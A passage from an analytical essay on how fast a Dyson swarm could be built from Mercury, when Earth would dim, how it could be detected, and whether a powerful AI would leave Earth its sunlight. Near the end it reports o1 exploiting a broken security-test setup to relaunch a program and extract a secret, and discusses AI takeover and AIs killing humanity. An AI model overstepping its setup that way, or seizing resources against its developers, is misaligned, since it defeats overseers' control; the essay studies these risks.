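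The second-law objection does apply to another idea, which is to heat Mercury with mirrors until its atoms fly off into space. Mirrors cannot heat anything above the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvin. At that temperature, iron atoms average only 1.5 kilometres per second (arithmetic), well below Mercury's escape speed of about 4.3. At 97,000 kelvin, they would average 6 kilometres per second, which is fast enough to escape.

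The most interesting suggestion is to throw rock a few hundred metres up and have a heavy spacecraft catch it as it passes low overhead. About half the energy would become heat in the spacecraft, which could radiate it away far from the mine. The essay leaves open how large the spacecraft would have to be to survive the impact and how soon it could return for another load.

Using less material, or getting it from somewhere other than Mercury, would be simpler. Sandberg has said he now prefers lightweight foil, held up by the pressure of sunlight, to the heavier collectors in the paper. He thinks the largest asteroids would then supply enough material, so Mercury would not have to be dismantled. Asteroids have very weak gravity, and a thousand small mines can shed heat more easily than one large one.

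The asteroid belt has a mass of about 2.4 × 10²¹ kilograms, less than 1% of Mercury's. Spread over a full sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, it works out to 57 grams per square metre. That is more than a foil needs but little for a collector with an engine, so a complete swarm made from asteroids would need very light equipment. The belt also gets about a fiftieth of the sunlight that Mercury does, which would slow early growth unless the builders moved material inwards or sent power outwards.

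### Refining the rock and running the machines

The model's figures imply that about 80 million joules are left for refining each kilogram of rock, or 160 million for each kilogram that becomes a collector. Smelting aluminium on Earth takes roughly 50 million joules of electricity per kilogram, and purifying silicon for solar cells takes about 200 million. The allowance is therefore reasonable for mirrors and metal frames but slightly too small for collectors made entirely of purified silicon.

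Mercury is about 70% metal, but iron would be scarce at first because most of it is in the core. *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* puts the crust at only 1% iron by weight, with 29% silicon, 10% magnesium and 7% aluminium. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that the first collectors might need to contain less iron. Aluminium also makes good mirrors, so the shortage need not prevent construction. The crust is about 35 kilometres thick. By simple arithmetic, if half of it were usable, it would provide enough material for roughly 2% coverage at the weight assumed in the model. That would dim Earth noticeably without any mining of the core, which the builders would have to cool first.

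Elements that the machines need in small amounts could cause more trouble. Computer chips and solar cells need traces of elements such as boron and phosphorus, and many refining methods use water or carbon, which are scarce on most of Mercury's surface. Spacecraft with ion engines would need a propellant such as argon. Mirrors with heat engines could replace solar cells, but every collector would still need some electronics for steering.

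The model's largest gap is that its equation describes only how the collectors multiply, when the mines, launchers, refineries and factories would have to multiply just as quickly. The first square kilometre of panels would support a mine that launches a million tonnes of rock a year. A year before the end of construction, the launchers would have to launch about 45 kilograms into space every second from each square metre of the planet (arithmetic).

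Armstrong and Sandberg deal with this by assuming that machines can eventually do any task that people can, including building new machines and factories. They consider this plausible within the next few millennia, but don't forecast it for this century. They also believe that a major government could set up a small mining operation on Mercury today, at great cost. That seems optimistic, since no spacecraft has soft-landed there. We would also learn little from a small operation about one that builds itself.

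### Other estimates

Estimates for other planets range from decades to more than a thousand years, mainly because they describe very different projects. Dyson's example used Jupiter, and taking it apart would require the Sun's entire output for 800 years. In an appendix to his search for Dyson spheres, Carrigan points out that the builders would not have that much power at first, so construction would probably take much longer than 1,000 years. He also notes that people on Earth took between 100 and 1,000 years to build cathedrals and fortifications.

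His conclusion is reasonable for Jupiter but not for a swarm made from something smaller. Mercury takes about five million times less energy to dismantle than Jupiter (arithmetic), and the initial power shortage lasts only decades if the collectors can supply the energy to build more of them. The comparison with cathedrals is fair only if human workers have to do the building.

In *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere*, the physics student Jack Smith considered Mercury and Mars as a base and chose Mars. A spacecraft has to change its speed by 12.6 kilometres per second to enter orbit around Mercury but only 2.8 for Mars. Mars is also cooler, and its crust is 14% iron. The main disadvantage is that sunlight there is about 23 times weaker than at Mercury.

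Smith's satellites would orbit Mars rather than the Sun. He estimates that construction could begin by 2040, and that within fifty years some 5.5 billion satellites could match the 18 terawatts that people used in 2019. That works out to launching three or four satellites every second on average. The swarm would still yield only one part in 21 trillion of the Sun's output. The paper's abstract gives the swarm's efficiency as 0.74 to 2.77% of the Sun's output, but this must mean the share of the sunlight striking the satellites that becomes useful power, because 1% of the Sun's output would be 200 billion times what people use.

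His reasons for preferring Mars also depend on how much equipment has to come from Earth. If machines could make nearly everything on site, only the first load would have to make the difficult journey to Mercury, and the stronger sunlight there would soon compensate for that difficulty.

A newer paper, *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, says that a swarm made from Mercury could be complete "in a matter of decades". It relies on the same feedback loop without testing it, so it adds little independent support. It also says the risk of collisions makes it doubtful that anyone could maintain such a swarm for very long.

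The same paper describes drones that mine the dwarf planet Ceres for carbon to make the cable of a giant sunshade. They start with a capacity of one tonne a year and double it annually, and the paper allows 50 years to make 6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms. The drones would need about 52 (arithmetic). An error of nearly a factor of four in the total therefore adds only two years. This shows why people who accept the feedback loop tend to agree on a timescale of decades, even when their other numbers are rough.

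### How fast could an automated industry double?

How long a swarm would take to build depends almost entirely on the doubling time, so the most useful evidence may come from research on industry on Earth. Damon Binder, who studies catastrophic risks at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) how quickly an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work.

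Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 table covers 402 industries, and companion tables list the machines and buildings each one needs. From these, he calculates the maximum rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested their output and built robots instead of hiring workers. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this rate.

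Physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. This rate does not depend on new inventions. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the rate would hardly change, because they are a small part of total production. If the economy reinvested only half its output and people consumed the rest, it would double every 20 months. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

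The start would be slower because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Binder expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. He also stresses that current AI is not close to doing everything human workers can do.

In an interview summarised in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that shortages of raw materials would not be a hard barrier and that a fast-growing economy would favour cheap, disposable infrastructure. This would suit a swarm, because collectors that wore out after a few years would still have returned what was invested in them hundreds of times over in the model.

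Critics of such rapid growth often point out that opening a mine takes years and that poorer deposits take more work to exploit. Defenders answer that a three-year delay does not mean a three-year doubling time, because an industry that doubles its robots every year can start eight times as many mines after three years as it could at the start. The arithmetic is correct, and it also explains how Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm can double in eight months despite a five-year delay. But this works only if the industry can devote a growing share of its effort to projects that are not yet productive. Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little harm.

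Past growth rates are a reason for more caution. Even industrial growth of 15% a year, which is very fast by historical standards, doubles output only every five years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production of humanoid robots doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but only about 16,000 were made in 2025, and most buyers were not using them for productive work. Production of robotic arms, which already do useful work in factories, doubled only about every eight years. Nobody has yet observed the growth Binder describes. These figures do not refute his calculation, however, because it assumes robots that can do any job, and demand for such robots would be much greater.

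A complete swarm at Mercury's distance has about 4.2 × 10¹⁶ times the area of the first square kilometre of panels, which takes just over 55 doublings. The table shows how long these would take if the doubling time never changed and heat did not get in the way (arithmetic):

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | From 1 km² to a complete swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 months | Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions | 39 years |
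| 1 year | Binder, with everything reinvested | 55 years |
| 20 months | Binder, with half reinvested | 92 years |
| 2 years | Binder's approximate figure without fossil fuels | 110 years |
| 8 years | Production of robotic arms, from Epoch AI | 450 years |
| 500 years | A self-copying space probe designed in 1980 | 28,000 years |

The last row is based on a design by the engineer Robert Freitas. Armstrong and Sandberg call his 500-tonne machine extraordinarily conservative. It would take 500 years to copy itself, and it would spend much of that time gathering fuel.

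Binder's figures seem the best guide to what a fully automated industry could do on Earth, but applying them to space is a guess. An industry on Earth has air, water, rich ores and thousands of existing suppliers. Near Mercury it would have to replace all of these, although the sunlight would be about 45 times stronger than the day-and-night average on the ground in Earth's sunnier regions. Nobody knows whether the stronger sunlight would outweigh the loss of Earth's advantages.

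Growth on Earth or the Moon could also give a swarm a head start. Musk's proposed lunar factories would make 294,000 square kilometres of panels a year. Builders who began with one year's production would skip the first 18 doublings, a third of the total (arithmetic). They would still have to move the panels closer to the Sun and build an industry there that could sustain the same rate of growth.

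### What anyone has shown can be built

The energy and raw material for a swarm exist, and no known law of physics prevents machines from copying themselves, since living things do it. But the engineering is at a very early stage. Railguns have fired projectiles of a few kilograms at about 2.5 kilometres per second, a little over half the speed needed to escape Mercury. In 1975, engineers in California beamed about 30 kilowatts of microwave power across 1.5 kilometres. Spacecraft have brought back less than 150 grams of material from asteroids.

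Self-copying is further behind. In 1980, NASA studied a lunar factory that could reproduce itself, but nobody built one. Some hobbyists' 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and chips and assemble the printer.

An early swarm could import its chips from Earth, so its builders would not have to reproduce the most complicated supply chain in the world. But even at one milligram of chip per square metre of collector, a swarm with 1% coverage would need about 420 billion tonnes of chips (arithmetic). Long before the swarm reached that size, the builders would need chip factories in space, and machines that could build more of those factories.

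## When during construction would Earth be harmed, and how much warning would there be?

In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, Earth keeps more than 99% of its sunlight until after Mercury has been dismantled, then loses the rest in about five years. Dimming would take just over two years to grow from 1% to 9%, the level that froze the oceans in two climate models. Astronomers watching Mercury could have seen the construction well over a decade earlier. Collectors at L1, a point between Earth and the Sun, could do the same harm after far less building and with fewer early signs.

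### A calendar of dimming

Armstrong and Sandberg's figure of 31 years is the time needed to remove Mercury. In the model, rock takes five years to become a collector, and the swarm grows nearly 140-fold in that time, so less than 1% of the swarm is in place when the last rock leaves Mercury. In one informal calendar, year 31 is wrongly given as the date when Earth goes dark, with nearly all the darkening in the last few years before it.

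The energy budget gives a similar answer. Suppose that mining grows at the model's rate until the planet is gone (arithmetic):

- Rock leaving at the end: 0.985 × 3.3 × 10²³ kg a year, or 1.0 × 10¹⁶ kg/s
- Power to lift it: 1.0 × 10¹⁶ × 9 × 10⁶ J/kg = 9.3 × 10²² W
- Total power delivered to Mercury, ten times as much: about 10²⁴ W
- Sunlight intercepted, three times as much again: 2.8 × 10²⁴ W, or 0.7% of the Sun's output

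The true share would be lower, because rock gets easier to lift as Mercury shrinks and its gravity weakens. With this included, coverage s years before the swarm is complete is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − e^(−0.985 × s))^0.6

The table applies this formula to an evenly spread swarm whose collectors do not shade each other, and keeps the published date for the end of Mercury. Solving the growth equation directly would make every date about four years later without changing the gaps between them. The last column assumes that mining stops on that date while the factories finish processing the rock they already have (arithmetic).

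| Dimming | Year | Eventual dimming if only mining stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 27.4 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 29.7 | 14% |
| 0.44% | 31.2 (Mercury gone) | 100% |
| 1% | 32.1 | 100% |
| 9% | 34.3 | 100% |
| 50% | 35.8 | 100% |
| 100% | 36.2 | 100% |

Stopping the mines would therefore achieve very little by the time anyone on the ground noticed a change. When the dimming reached 0.1%, the factories would already hold enough rock to increase it to 14%. To prevent that, someone would have to stop the factories or move the finished collectors.

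People would go hungry long before the oceans froze. Crop yields would be 0.5–4% lower in year 32. Between the middle of year 34 and the end of year 35, there would stop being enough food for everyone, even if people shared it perfectly and Earth stayed warm. Ice spreads slowly, and an evenly distributed swarm would replace most of the lost warmth, so the Snowball threshold matters mainly if the builders stop partway and leave Earth dim, especially if their collectors send it little heat.

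A swarm within 10° of the plane of Earth's orbit would dim Earth 5.8 times as much as an evenly spread one, so the early thresholds would arrive about 1.8 years sooner. Loose rock waiting to be processed could also change the dates by blocking light. If all of Mercury were broken into boulders one metre in radius, they would cover only about 0.1% of the sphere at Mercury's distance from the Sun, but pebbles one centimetre in radius would cover about 11% (arithmetic).

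Heat would have the opposite effect, because it might limit the builders to removing 1% of Mercury every 22 years. At that rate, collectors as heavy as the model's would increase dimming by one percentage point every 22 years, reaching 9% in about two centuries. Foil a hundred times lighter would increase dimming by 4.5 points a year, reaching 9% in about two years (arithmetic).

### How much warning each growth rate gives

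While growth is exponential, the warning time depends only on the doubling time and the smallest change people can detect. Going from 0.01% to 9% takes 9.8 doublings, from 0.1% it takes 6.5, and from 1% it takes 3.2. The second column below gives how long it would take to turn rock into a working collector for each doubling time in the model (arithmetic).

| Doubling time | Rock to collector | From 0.01% to 9% | From 0.1% to 9% | From 1% to 9% |
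|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 months | 10 months | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| 8.4 months | 5 years | 6.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 2 years | 17 years | 20 years | 13 years | 6 years |
| 5 years | 50 years | 49 years | 32 years | 16 years |

A doubling time of two years is close to Binder's estimate for an automated industry on Earth without fossil fuels. At that pace, people would have time to build some food factories even if they did nothing until dimming reached 1%. If the doubling time were one month, they would have about one growing season.

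### What satellites could detect

Satellites have measured total solar irradiance almost continuously since 1978. Their absolute accuracy is now about 0.03%, or 0.4 watts per square metre, according to *Irradiance Variations of the Sun and Sun-Like Stars* (2021). Older instruments were much less accurate. *Solar Irradiance Variability and Climate* (2013) describes a difference of about 0.35% between readings from satellites launched in the 1980s and 1990s and those from NASA's Total Irradiance Monitor, launched in 2003. A real dimming of that size would already reduce harvests slightly.

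A single instrument can track changes much smaller than its absolute error. *Reconstruction of total solar irradiance 1974-2009* (2012) gives TIM's noise as about 2 parts per million and its drift as less than 10 parts per million a year. Across the whole satellite record, *Solar cycle variation in solar irradiance* (2014) puts the uncertainty in long-term stability at about 20 parts per million (0.002%) a year. If instrument error were the only limit, scientists could detect a swarm well before it blocked 0.01% of Earth's sunlight.

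The Sun's own variation is a bigger problem. Its output falls by roughly 0.02% a year after the peak of its eleven-year cycle, which could look like the start of a swarm. It also dips for about a week at a time. If a swarm doubled every 8.4 months, the yearly increase in its dimming would match the Sun's yearly decline in the middle of year 28, when the swarm blocked about 0.03% of the light. Within another year or two, the dimming would be too large for the cycle to explain. People relying on irradiance alone would therefore have four to six years of warning before dimming reached 9% (arithmetic).

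Slow growth is harder to recognise but leaves much more time. If the swarm doubled every five years, scientists would have to compare similar points in successive solar cycles. Multiplying a drift of 20 parts per million a year by eleven years gives an uncertainty of 0.022%, so they might detect the swarm at about 0.03%, some 41 years before it reached 9%. This estimate is optimistic, because one solar minimum can differ from the next. *Methodology to create a new Total Solar Irradiance record* (2017) also finds that the uncertainty depends on the timescale, so multiplying a yearly drift by the number of years is incorrect.

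A break in the satellite record would make detection even harder. Scientists would have to compare the old and new instruments by their absolute readings, and could miss a change of a few hundredths of a per cent. The swarm's infrared would interfere less with the measurements, because radiometers view the Sun through a narrow opening and most of the infrared would come from collectors spread across a wide area of sky.

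### Signs that would appear much earlier

People could detect the construction before the Sun noticeably dimmed. By year 15 of the model, the collectors would have as much area as Mercury's disc. By year 16, waste heat from mining would equal all the sunlight Mercury absorbs, doubling the planet's infrared glow, while the swarm would block about one part in 700 million of the sunlight reaching Earth. By about year 22, Mercury's surface would reach 2,000 kelvin, and even its night side would glow visibly (arithmetic).

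Mercury's infrared glow would reach twice its normal level 26 doublings before a 9% dimming. That would give 18 years of warning in the model, 52 years if each doubling took two years, and just over two years if each took one month. Asteroid mines would be less obvious because they would be small and scattered, but together they would still give off a lot of heat. Launches from Earth or the Moon would probably reveal either project before its heat did.

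These signs would show that somebody was building on a huge scale, but not which orbits the finished collectors would use. Observers could determine whether Earth would lose its light only in the later stages of construction.

### The same calendar at L1

A 9% dimming takes about 14 million square kilometres of collectors at L1, compared with about 3.8 × 10¹⁵ for an even swarm at Mercury's distance. Starting from one square kilometre, the area at L1 takes 24 doublings and the swarm takes 52 (arithmetic):

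| Doubling time | 9% dimming from L1 | 9% dimming from an even swarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 years | 4.3 years |
| 8.4 months | 17 years | 36 years |
| 2 years | 47 years | 104 years |

These times assume that the industry keeps the same doubling time and sends every collector to L1. They omit the model's initial five-year wait, so the swarm's 36 years is slightly too short.

An industry on the Moon could darken Earth much sooner. If Musk's proposed factories made 294,000 square kilometres of panels in their first year, doubled their output every year and sent everything to L1, Earth would lose 1% of its sunlight after 2.6 years and 9% after 5.6 (arithmetic). Going from 1% to 9% would take three years, as it would for a swarm with the same doubling time, but no planet would have glowed for years beforehand as a warning. At the model's 3.92 kilograms per square metre, the collectors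 needed to block 9% would weigh 55 billion tonnes, a tiny fraction of Mercury's mass.

The structure would be easier to see. Collectors at L1 that hid 0.01% of the Sun would cover about 15,000 square kilometres. As a single round sheet, they would look wider than Mercury does when it crosses the Sun, and an amateur with a solar telescope could find them. Thousands of small sheets would be harder to spot by eye, but radar and launch records would still show them.

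### How long would the darkness last?

If the builders stopped adding collectors but kept maintaining them, Earth would stay dark. If they vanished, collisions would eventually clear most swarms. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki estimates how long an average collector would last before something hit it. For a thick shell of collectors on random orbits:

collision time = orbital period ÷ (2π × coverage)

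At Earth's distance from the Sun, this gives a full swarm about two months. Fragments from each collision would hit other collectors, so the whole swarm would break up sooner, in about 2.3 days. Objects at that distance orbit at 30 kilometres per second, and equipment as strong as today's satellites breaks at impact speeds of several hundred metres per second. The earliest fragments are too small to shatter a collector, but they blast out craters, and some of the debris is large enough to destroy other collectors. These times are rough because Lacki's simulations treat the swarm as one uniform region.

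Collectors nearer the Sun orbit faster, so they collide more often and more violently. By the same formulas, a full random swarm at Mercury's distance would break up in about six hours, one with 10% coverage in less than three days, and one with 1% coverage in about a month (arithmetic). These times start when the collectors stop steering, and automatic controls might keep them steering for years after the builders had gone.

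Project Dyson's *How Long Does a Dyson Swarm Last?* (2026) gives a much longer figure for an uncontrolled swarm, 41,000 years. The number comes from Lacki's paper, but it applies to about 340 planet-sized sheets meant for distant astronomers to notice. Those sheets would block less than a millionth of the Sun's light (arithmetic). Project Dyson also raises the useful question of how many collectors in a real swarm could lose control before their debris overwhelmed the rest, but it has no answer yet.

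Careful builders could make a swarm last far longer. Lacki suggests circular belts at gradually changing distances from the Sun, each tilted only slightly from its neighbours. The belts would not cross, so nothing would collide until an outside force disturbed them. At Earth's distance from the Sun, Jupiter's gravity would do that within a few hundred thousand years. It would stretch the orbits of belts tilted more than about 39° from Jupiter's orbit until they cut through other belts at high speed. A swarm with smaller tilts could last longer, but it would not surround the Sun completely.

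Jupiter and Venus would each take roughly 600,000 years to disturb the orbits of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun (calculated from Lacki's formulas). Sunlight might disturb thin collectors sooner. A rotating collector gives off more heat on one side than the other, and the uneven push slowly changes its orbit unless the design spreads the heat well.

In a dense swarm, even gentle bumps between neighbouring collectors could gradually mix the orbits until fast collisions destroyed the swarm, perhaps within tens of collision times. Wide gaps between belts would slow this down but would take up room that builders might want for more collectors. An industry interested only in power would have little reason to build a swarm that could outlast it, so the shorter lifetimes seem more likely.

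The break-up could briefly make Earth darker, because grinding a sheet into dust exposes material that was hidden inside it. If collectors half a millimetre thick became grains a thousandth of a millimetre in radius, they could block up to 375 times as much area. Even a swarm with 1% coverage could then block as much as 98% of Earth's sunlight (arithmetic). This is an upper limit, because the material would not all reach that size at once. Lacki expects sunlight to blow the finest dust away in about one orbit, or three months at Mercury's distance, but a few months of darkness could still destroy a harvest.

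A swarm whose machines repaired and replaced each other could keep Earth dark long after its builders had gone. The collectors would not necessarily run out of propellant, because Lacki calculates that the pressure of sunlight might be enough to correct the gradual effect of the planets' gravity on their orbits.

Without steering, collectors at L1 would stop shading Earth much sooner, because their position there is unstable. A small displacement grows about 2.7-fold every 23 days, so a collector one kilometre out of place would drift 14,000 kilometres in about seven months (arithmetic) and no longer be between Earth and the Sun.

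## Could the builders leave Earth its sunlight, and would they?

The builders could leave Earth its sunlight and lose very little energy. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a gap wide enough to give Earth normal daylight would take about 0.0014% of a complete swarm's output. That is 30,000 times the figure people usually quote, but it is still very small. Whether the builders would leave the gap depends on what they want. People who argue about this mostly agree that the loss would be tiny, but disagree about whether a powerful AI would have any wish to accept it.

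### How wide the gap must be

The usual figure, 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, is the share of the Sun's light that lands on Earth. The gap could be that small only if the Sun were a point. In fact the Sun is 109 times as wide as Earth, and every part of its face sends light to every part of Earth's daylit side. These rays fill a long, tapering cone, as wide as the Sun at one end and as wide as Earth at the other. The swarm has to leave the whole cone clear. If x is the swarm's distance from the Sun in AU, then:

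gap radius = R☉ × (1 − x) + R × x

R☉ is the Sun's radius and R is Earth's. At Mercury's distance (arithmetic):

- Radius of the gap: 695,700 km × 0.613 + 6,371 km × 0.387 = 429,000 km
- Angle from the Sun's centre: 429,000 ÷ 57.9 million = 0.0074 radians, or 0.42°
- Share of the sphere: 0.0074² ÷ 4 = 1.4 × 10⁻⁵

The gap costs more in a swarm closer to the Sun and less in one farther out:

| Distance of the swarm | Radius of the gap | Share of the swarm's output |
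|---|---|---|
| 0.1 AU | 627,000 km | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mercury's (0.39 AU) | 429,000 km | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Venus's (0.72 AU) | 197,000 km | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| L1's (0.99 AU) | 13,300 km | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

A hole the same angular size as Earth, seen from the Sun, would be nearly useless. At Mercury's distance, its radius would be about 2,470 km, almost exactly Mercury's radius. Mercury blocks about 0.003% of Earth's sunlight when it crosses the Sun's face, so a hole of the same size would let through about 0.003%. Noon would be about as bright as 13 full moons. Averaged over the day and the globe, the sea would get about a third of the dimmest light in which anyone has seen algae grow (arithmetic).

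Nearly all the light that passes through the full-sized gap would miss Earth, because it would have spread over a circle 2.2 million km in radius by the time it reached Earth's distance. Builders who wanted this light could place more collectors at L1's distance, leaving a hole 13,300 km in radius for Earth's share. This would cut the total loss from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output. But these collectors would receive only about 350 watts per square metre on average, compared with 9,090 at Mercury's distance (arithmetic), so builders would probably fill the inner swarm first and might never add them.

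### How moving collectors could avoid the gap

A gap that lets sunlight reach Earth has to follow Earth around the Sun once a year, while a collector at Mercury's distance orbits the Sun in 88 days. A fixed hole in the swarm would not work, because collectors would keep moving into the path of Earth's light.

*Welfare Biology and AI*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests two ways to keep sunlight reaching Earth. The first is to leave an empty band all the way around the swarm in the plane of Earth's orbit, which the essay estimates would reduce the swarm's output by a fraction of 4 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate treats the Sun as a point, which makes the band only 0.005° wide. To allow for the Sun's actual size, the band would have to reach 0.42° above and below the plane and would take up 0.74% of the sphere, over 170 times as much.

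A worse problem with the band is that no choice of ordinary orbits could keep it empty. A collector that moves under gravity alone stays in a plane through the Sun's centre, so it either stays in the plane of Earth's orbit or crosses that plane twice on every trip around the Sun.

The essay also proposes giving collectors engines and sensors so that they can avoid blocking Earth's sunlight. Its estimate of the fraction of output lost, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, again treats the Sun as a point, but the idea is sound. In an even swarm at Mercury's distance, an average collector would enter the gap about once every 30 years and stay for a little under four hours. A flat collector could keep its orbit and turn edge-on to Earth until it had passed, which would almost eliminate its shadow. It would lose an average of seven minutes of working time a year, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of the total, which equals the share of the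 sphere that the gap occupies (arithmetic).

Leaving Earth its sunlight depends on working controls, but any dense swarm needs those to prevent collisions. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) notes that builders could actively manage a swarm. The forum essay adds that Earth's daylight would need permanent upkeep, because collectors would fail and drift between Earth and the Sun. If builders stopped clearing them away, dead collectors would dim Earth's sunlight by roughly the fraction of the sphere they covered.

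Careful timing could replace most of the turning. For example, a collector at about 0.40 AU could circle the Sun exactly four times a year. It would then be at the same point in its orbit every time Earth lined up with either of the two places where that orbit crosses Earth's orbital plane. If it was well away from the crossing the first time, it would be every time. This rules out about 2% of the possible positions for orbits that pass over the Sun's poles and about 8% for orbits tilted by 10° (arithmetic). The method works only at certain distances from the Sun. The planets' gravity would also slowly disrupt the timing, so the collectors would still need some steering.

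Sunlight can hold up very light collectors, which gives the builders another option. The Sun's gravity and the pressure of its light weaken at the same rate with distance, so a sheet that balances at one distance balances at all of them. A black sheet that sheds its heat equally from both sides balances at 0.77 grams per square metre (arithmetic). Collectors this light could hover without orbiting and leave the 0.74% band empty. They could also circle the Sun once a year in step with Earth, which would keep the gap in one part of the swarm and reduce the share of sunlight given up to 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are some 5,000 times too heavy for this. Aluminium foil would have to be about 0.0003 millimetres thick, with nothing attached, to be light enough.

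Builders could also block the direct light and send Earth a replacement. The LessWrong question *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* asks what would happen to Earth if a "moderately nice" AI left it alone but turned the rest of the solar system into collectors. It mentions the suggestion that such an AI could probably redirect sunlight to Earth using few resources.

Physics would allow the builders to keep Earth lit. A mirror cannot look brighter than the Sun, so to supply full daylight it must look at least as large as the Sun. If the thin belt at Mercury's distance hid the Sun from Earth, a mirror near Earth but 2.2 million km above the belt's plane would still receive light from the whole Sun. The mirror would need a radius of at least 10,300 km, and something would have to hold it in place, but its area would be less than a ten-millionth of a full swarm's. The builders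 could also use lamps. If it took three watts of collected sunlight to make one watt of lamplight, matching all the sunlight Earth receives would use 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the Sun's output (arithmetic).

### A gap does not keep out the heat

Earth could get all its sunlight back and still become uninhabitable. A complete inner swarm would send Earth about as much power in infrared as the Sun now sends in light. That heat is welcome if the sunlight is gone, but with a gap Earth would receive both. In the simple model with one layer of air (arithmetic):

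- Heat the surface radiates with sunlight alone: 390 W/m²
- Addition from the swarm's infrared: 340 W/m²
- Temperature at which the surface radiates 730 W/m²: 337 kelvin, or 64 °C

Even a swarm with 10% coverage would warm Earth by about 6 °C if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. Extra water vapour would probably make the warming greater.

The builders could prevent this with radiators that face north and south, or with a reflective screen near L1 that has a hole to let sunlight through. The swarm would look 46° wide from Earth, so the screen would need a radius of about 640,000 km and an area of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the swarm's (arithmetic). Neither remedy would take much of the builders' resources, but they would have to consider Earth's climate as well as its daylight.

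### Why Yudkowsky expects no gap

This discussion started with an essay by Yudkowsky that compares leaving Earth its sunlight to a rich man giving away a small sum. Yudkowsky puts the businessman Bernard Arnault's wealth at $170 billion. The share of that fortune that matches Earth's share of sunlight is $77.18, and Yudkowsky argues that Arnault would not send you $77.18 just because he could easily afford it. With the gap at its proper size, the sum works out to $2.3 million, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the amount.

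Yudkowsky says the analogy means that a powerful mind will not give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in, not that Arnault has never done any good. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but he would do it much more because he wanted the cookie than because he is rich. The analogy is aimed only at the argument that Earth would be safe because the solar system is so large.

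He also argues that a machine that did care would not need a large solar system. The human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive. The Sun's output works out to nearly 500 trillion times that.

A common reply is that people could trade for their sunlight. Economists since David Ricardo have taught that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. Yudkowsky works through an example with hot dogs and buns, in which trade cuts one country's labour from 26 hours to 25 and the other's from 50 to 45. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and it does not show that the stronger country gains more by letting the weaker one keep its land than by taking it. People stopped keeping most working horses once cars arrived, because the horses' labour was no longer worth their feed. To buy its sunlight,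 humanity would have to use it to make something that machines valued more than what the machines could make with the same light.

This seems right but incomplete. The theorem is about the gains from exchange, and it doesn't show that a party will be safe if it cannot stop the other from taking what it wants.

The weaker part of the essay is the assumption that some AI would want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky's reason is commercial: if a company's AI took a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. He also thinks training on hard problems produces persistence, citing OpenAI's o1 model. In a security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but the program had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a second mistake in the test's setup, and used it to launch a new copy of the program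 that output the text.

He also argues, on theoretical grounds, that an AI content with little might still build a successor that wasn't. He adds that if training gives an AI a hundred different goals, at least one is likely to be a goal that a bit more energy would always advance.

The o1 case is good evidence that training can produce determined and unexpected ways of finishing a task. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that never has enough, because the task had an end and the model reached it. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one insatiable AI that nobody stops.

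His colleague Nate Soares makes a related case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), which also assumes an AI with no concern for people. Soares writes that the living world would freeze when the AI enclosed the Sun. (A swarm spread evenly inside Earth's orbit would more likely leave it dark but unfrozen.) He gives two other reasons why the AI would kill people: living things contain energy that it could burn, and people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

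Fear of a rival is a stronger motive than the energy stored in plants. All the world's plants hold enough energy to run today's human economy for about 26 years, but the Sun gives off that much in less than a ten-thousandth of a second (own calculation). An AI might want the plants' energy early on, but burning forests would be pointless once it had a swarm of solar collectors.

### Why a little concern might be enough

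The best replies accept that a totally indifferent AI would be deadly, but question how likely total indifference is. In the comments on Soares's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing humanity would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion more resources, mostly by avoiding delay. He thinks keeping Earth liveable would slow the AI's expansion by something more like a month than a year. He also considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more plausible and much more important danger than a Dyson sphere.

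If leaving Earth its sunlight means giving up so little, he argues, even a very slight preference about humans would decide whether an AI did it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People already spend far more than that on protecting nature, helping strangers they barely care about and honouring gods they doubt exist. He thinks there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it, and that minds with perfectly simple, coherent goals are probably rare.

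Overall, Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%. His main reasons are that rival AIs might seize resources to win a war with each other, that a weak AI might have to kill people to gain control, and that an AI might have preferences that conflict with our survival. He lists a mere lack of interest in us last.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research set out the fullest version of this case in 2025, in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. It considers AIs that seize effectively all power against their developers' intentions. Greenblatt agrees that if the AIs had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But he estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, and he sees two broad reasons they might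 do so.

- The AIs might care slightly about people themselves.
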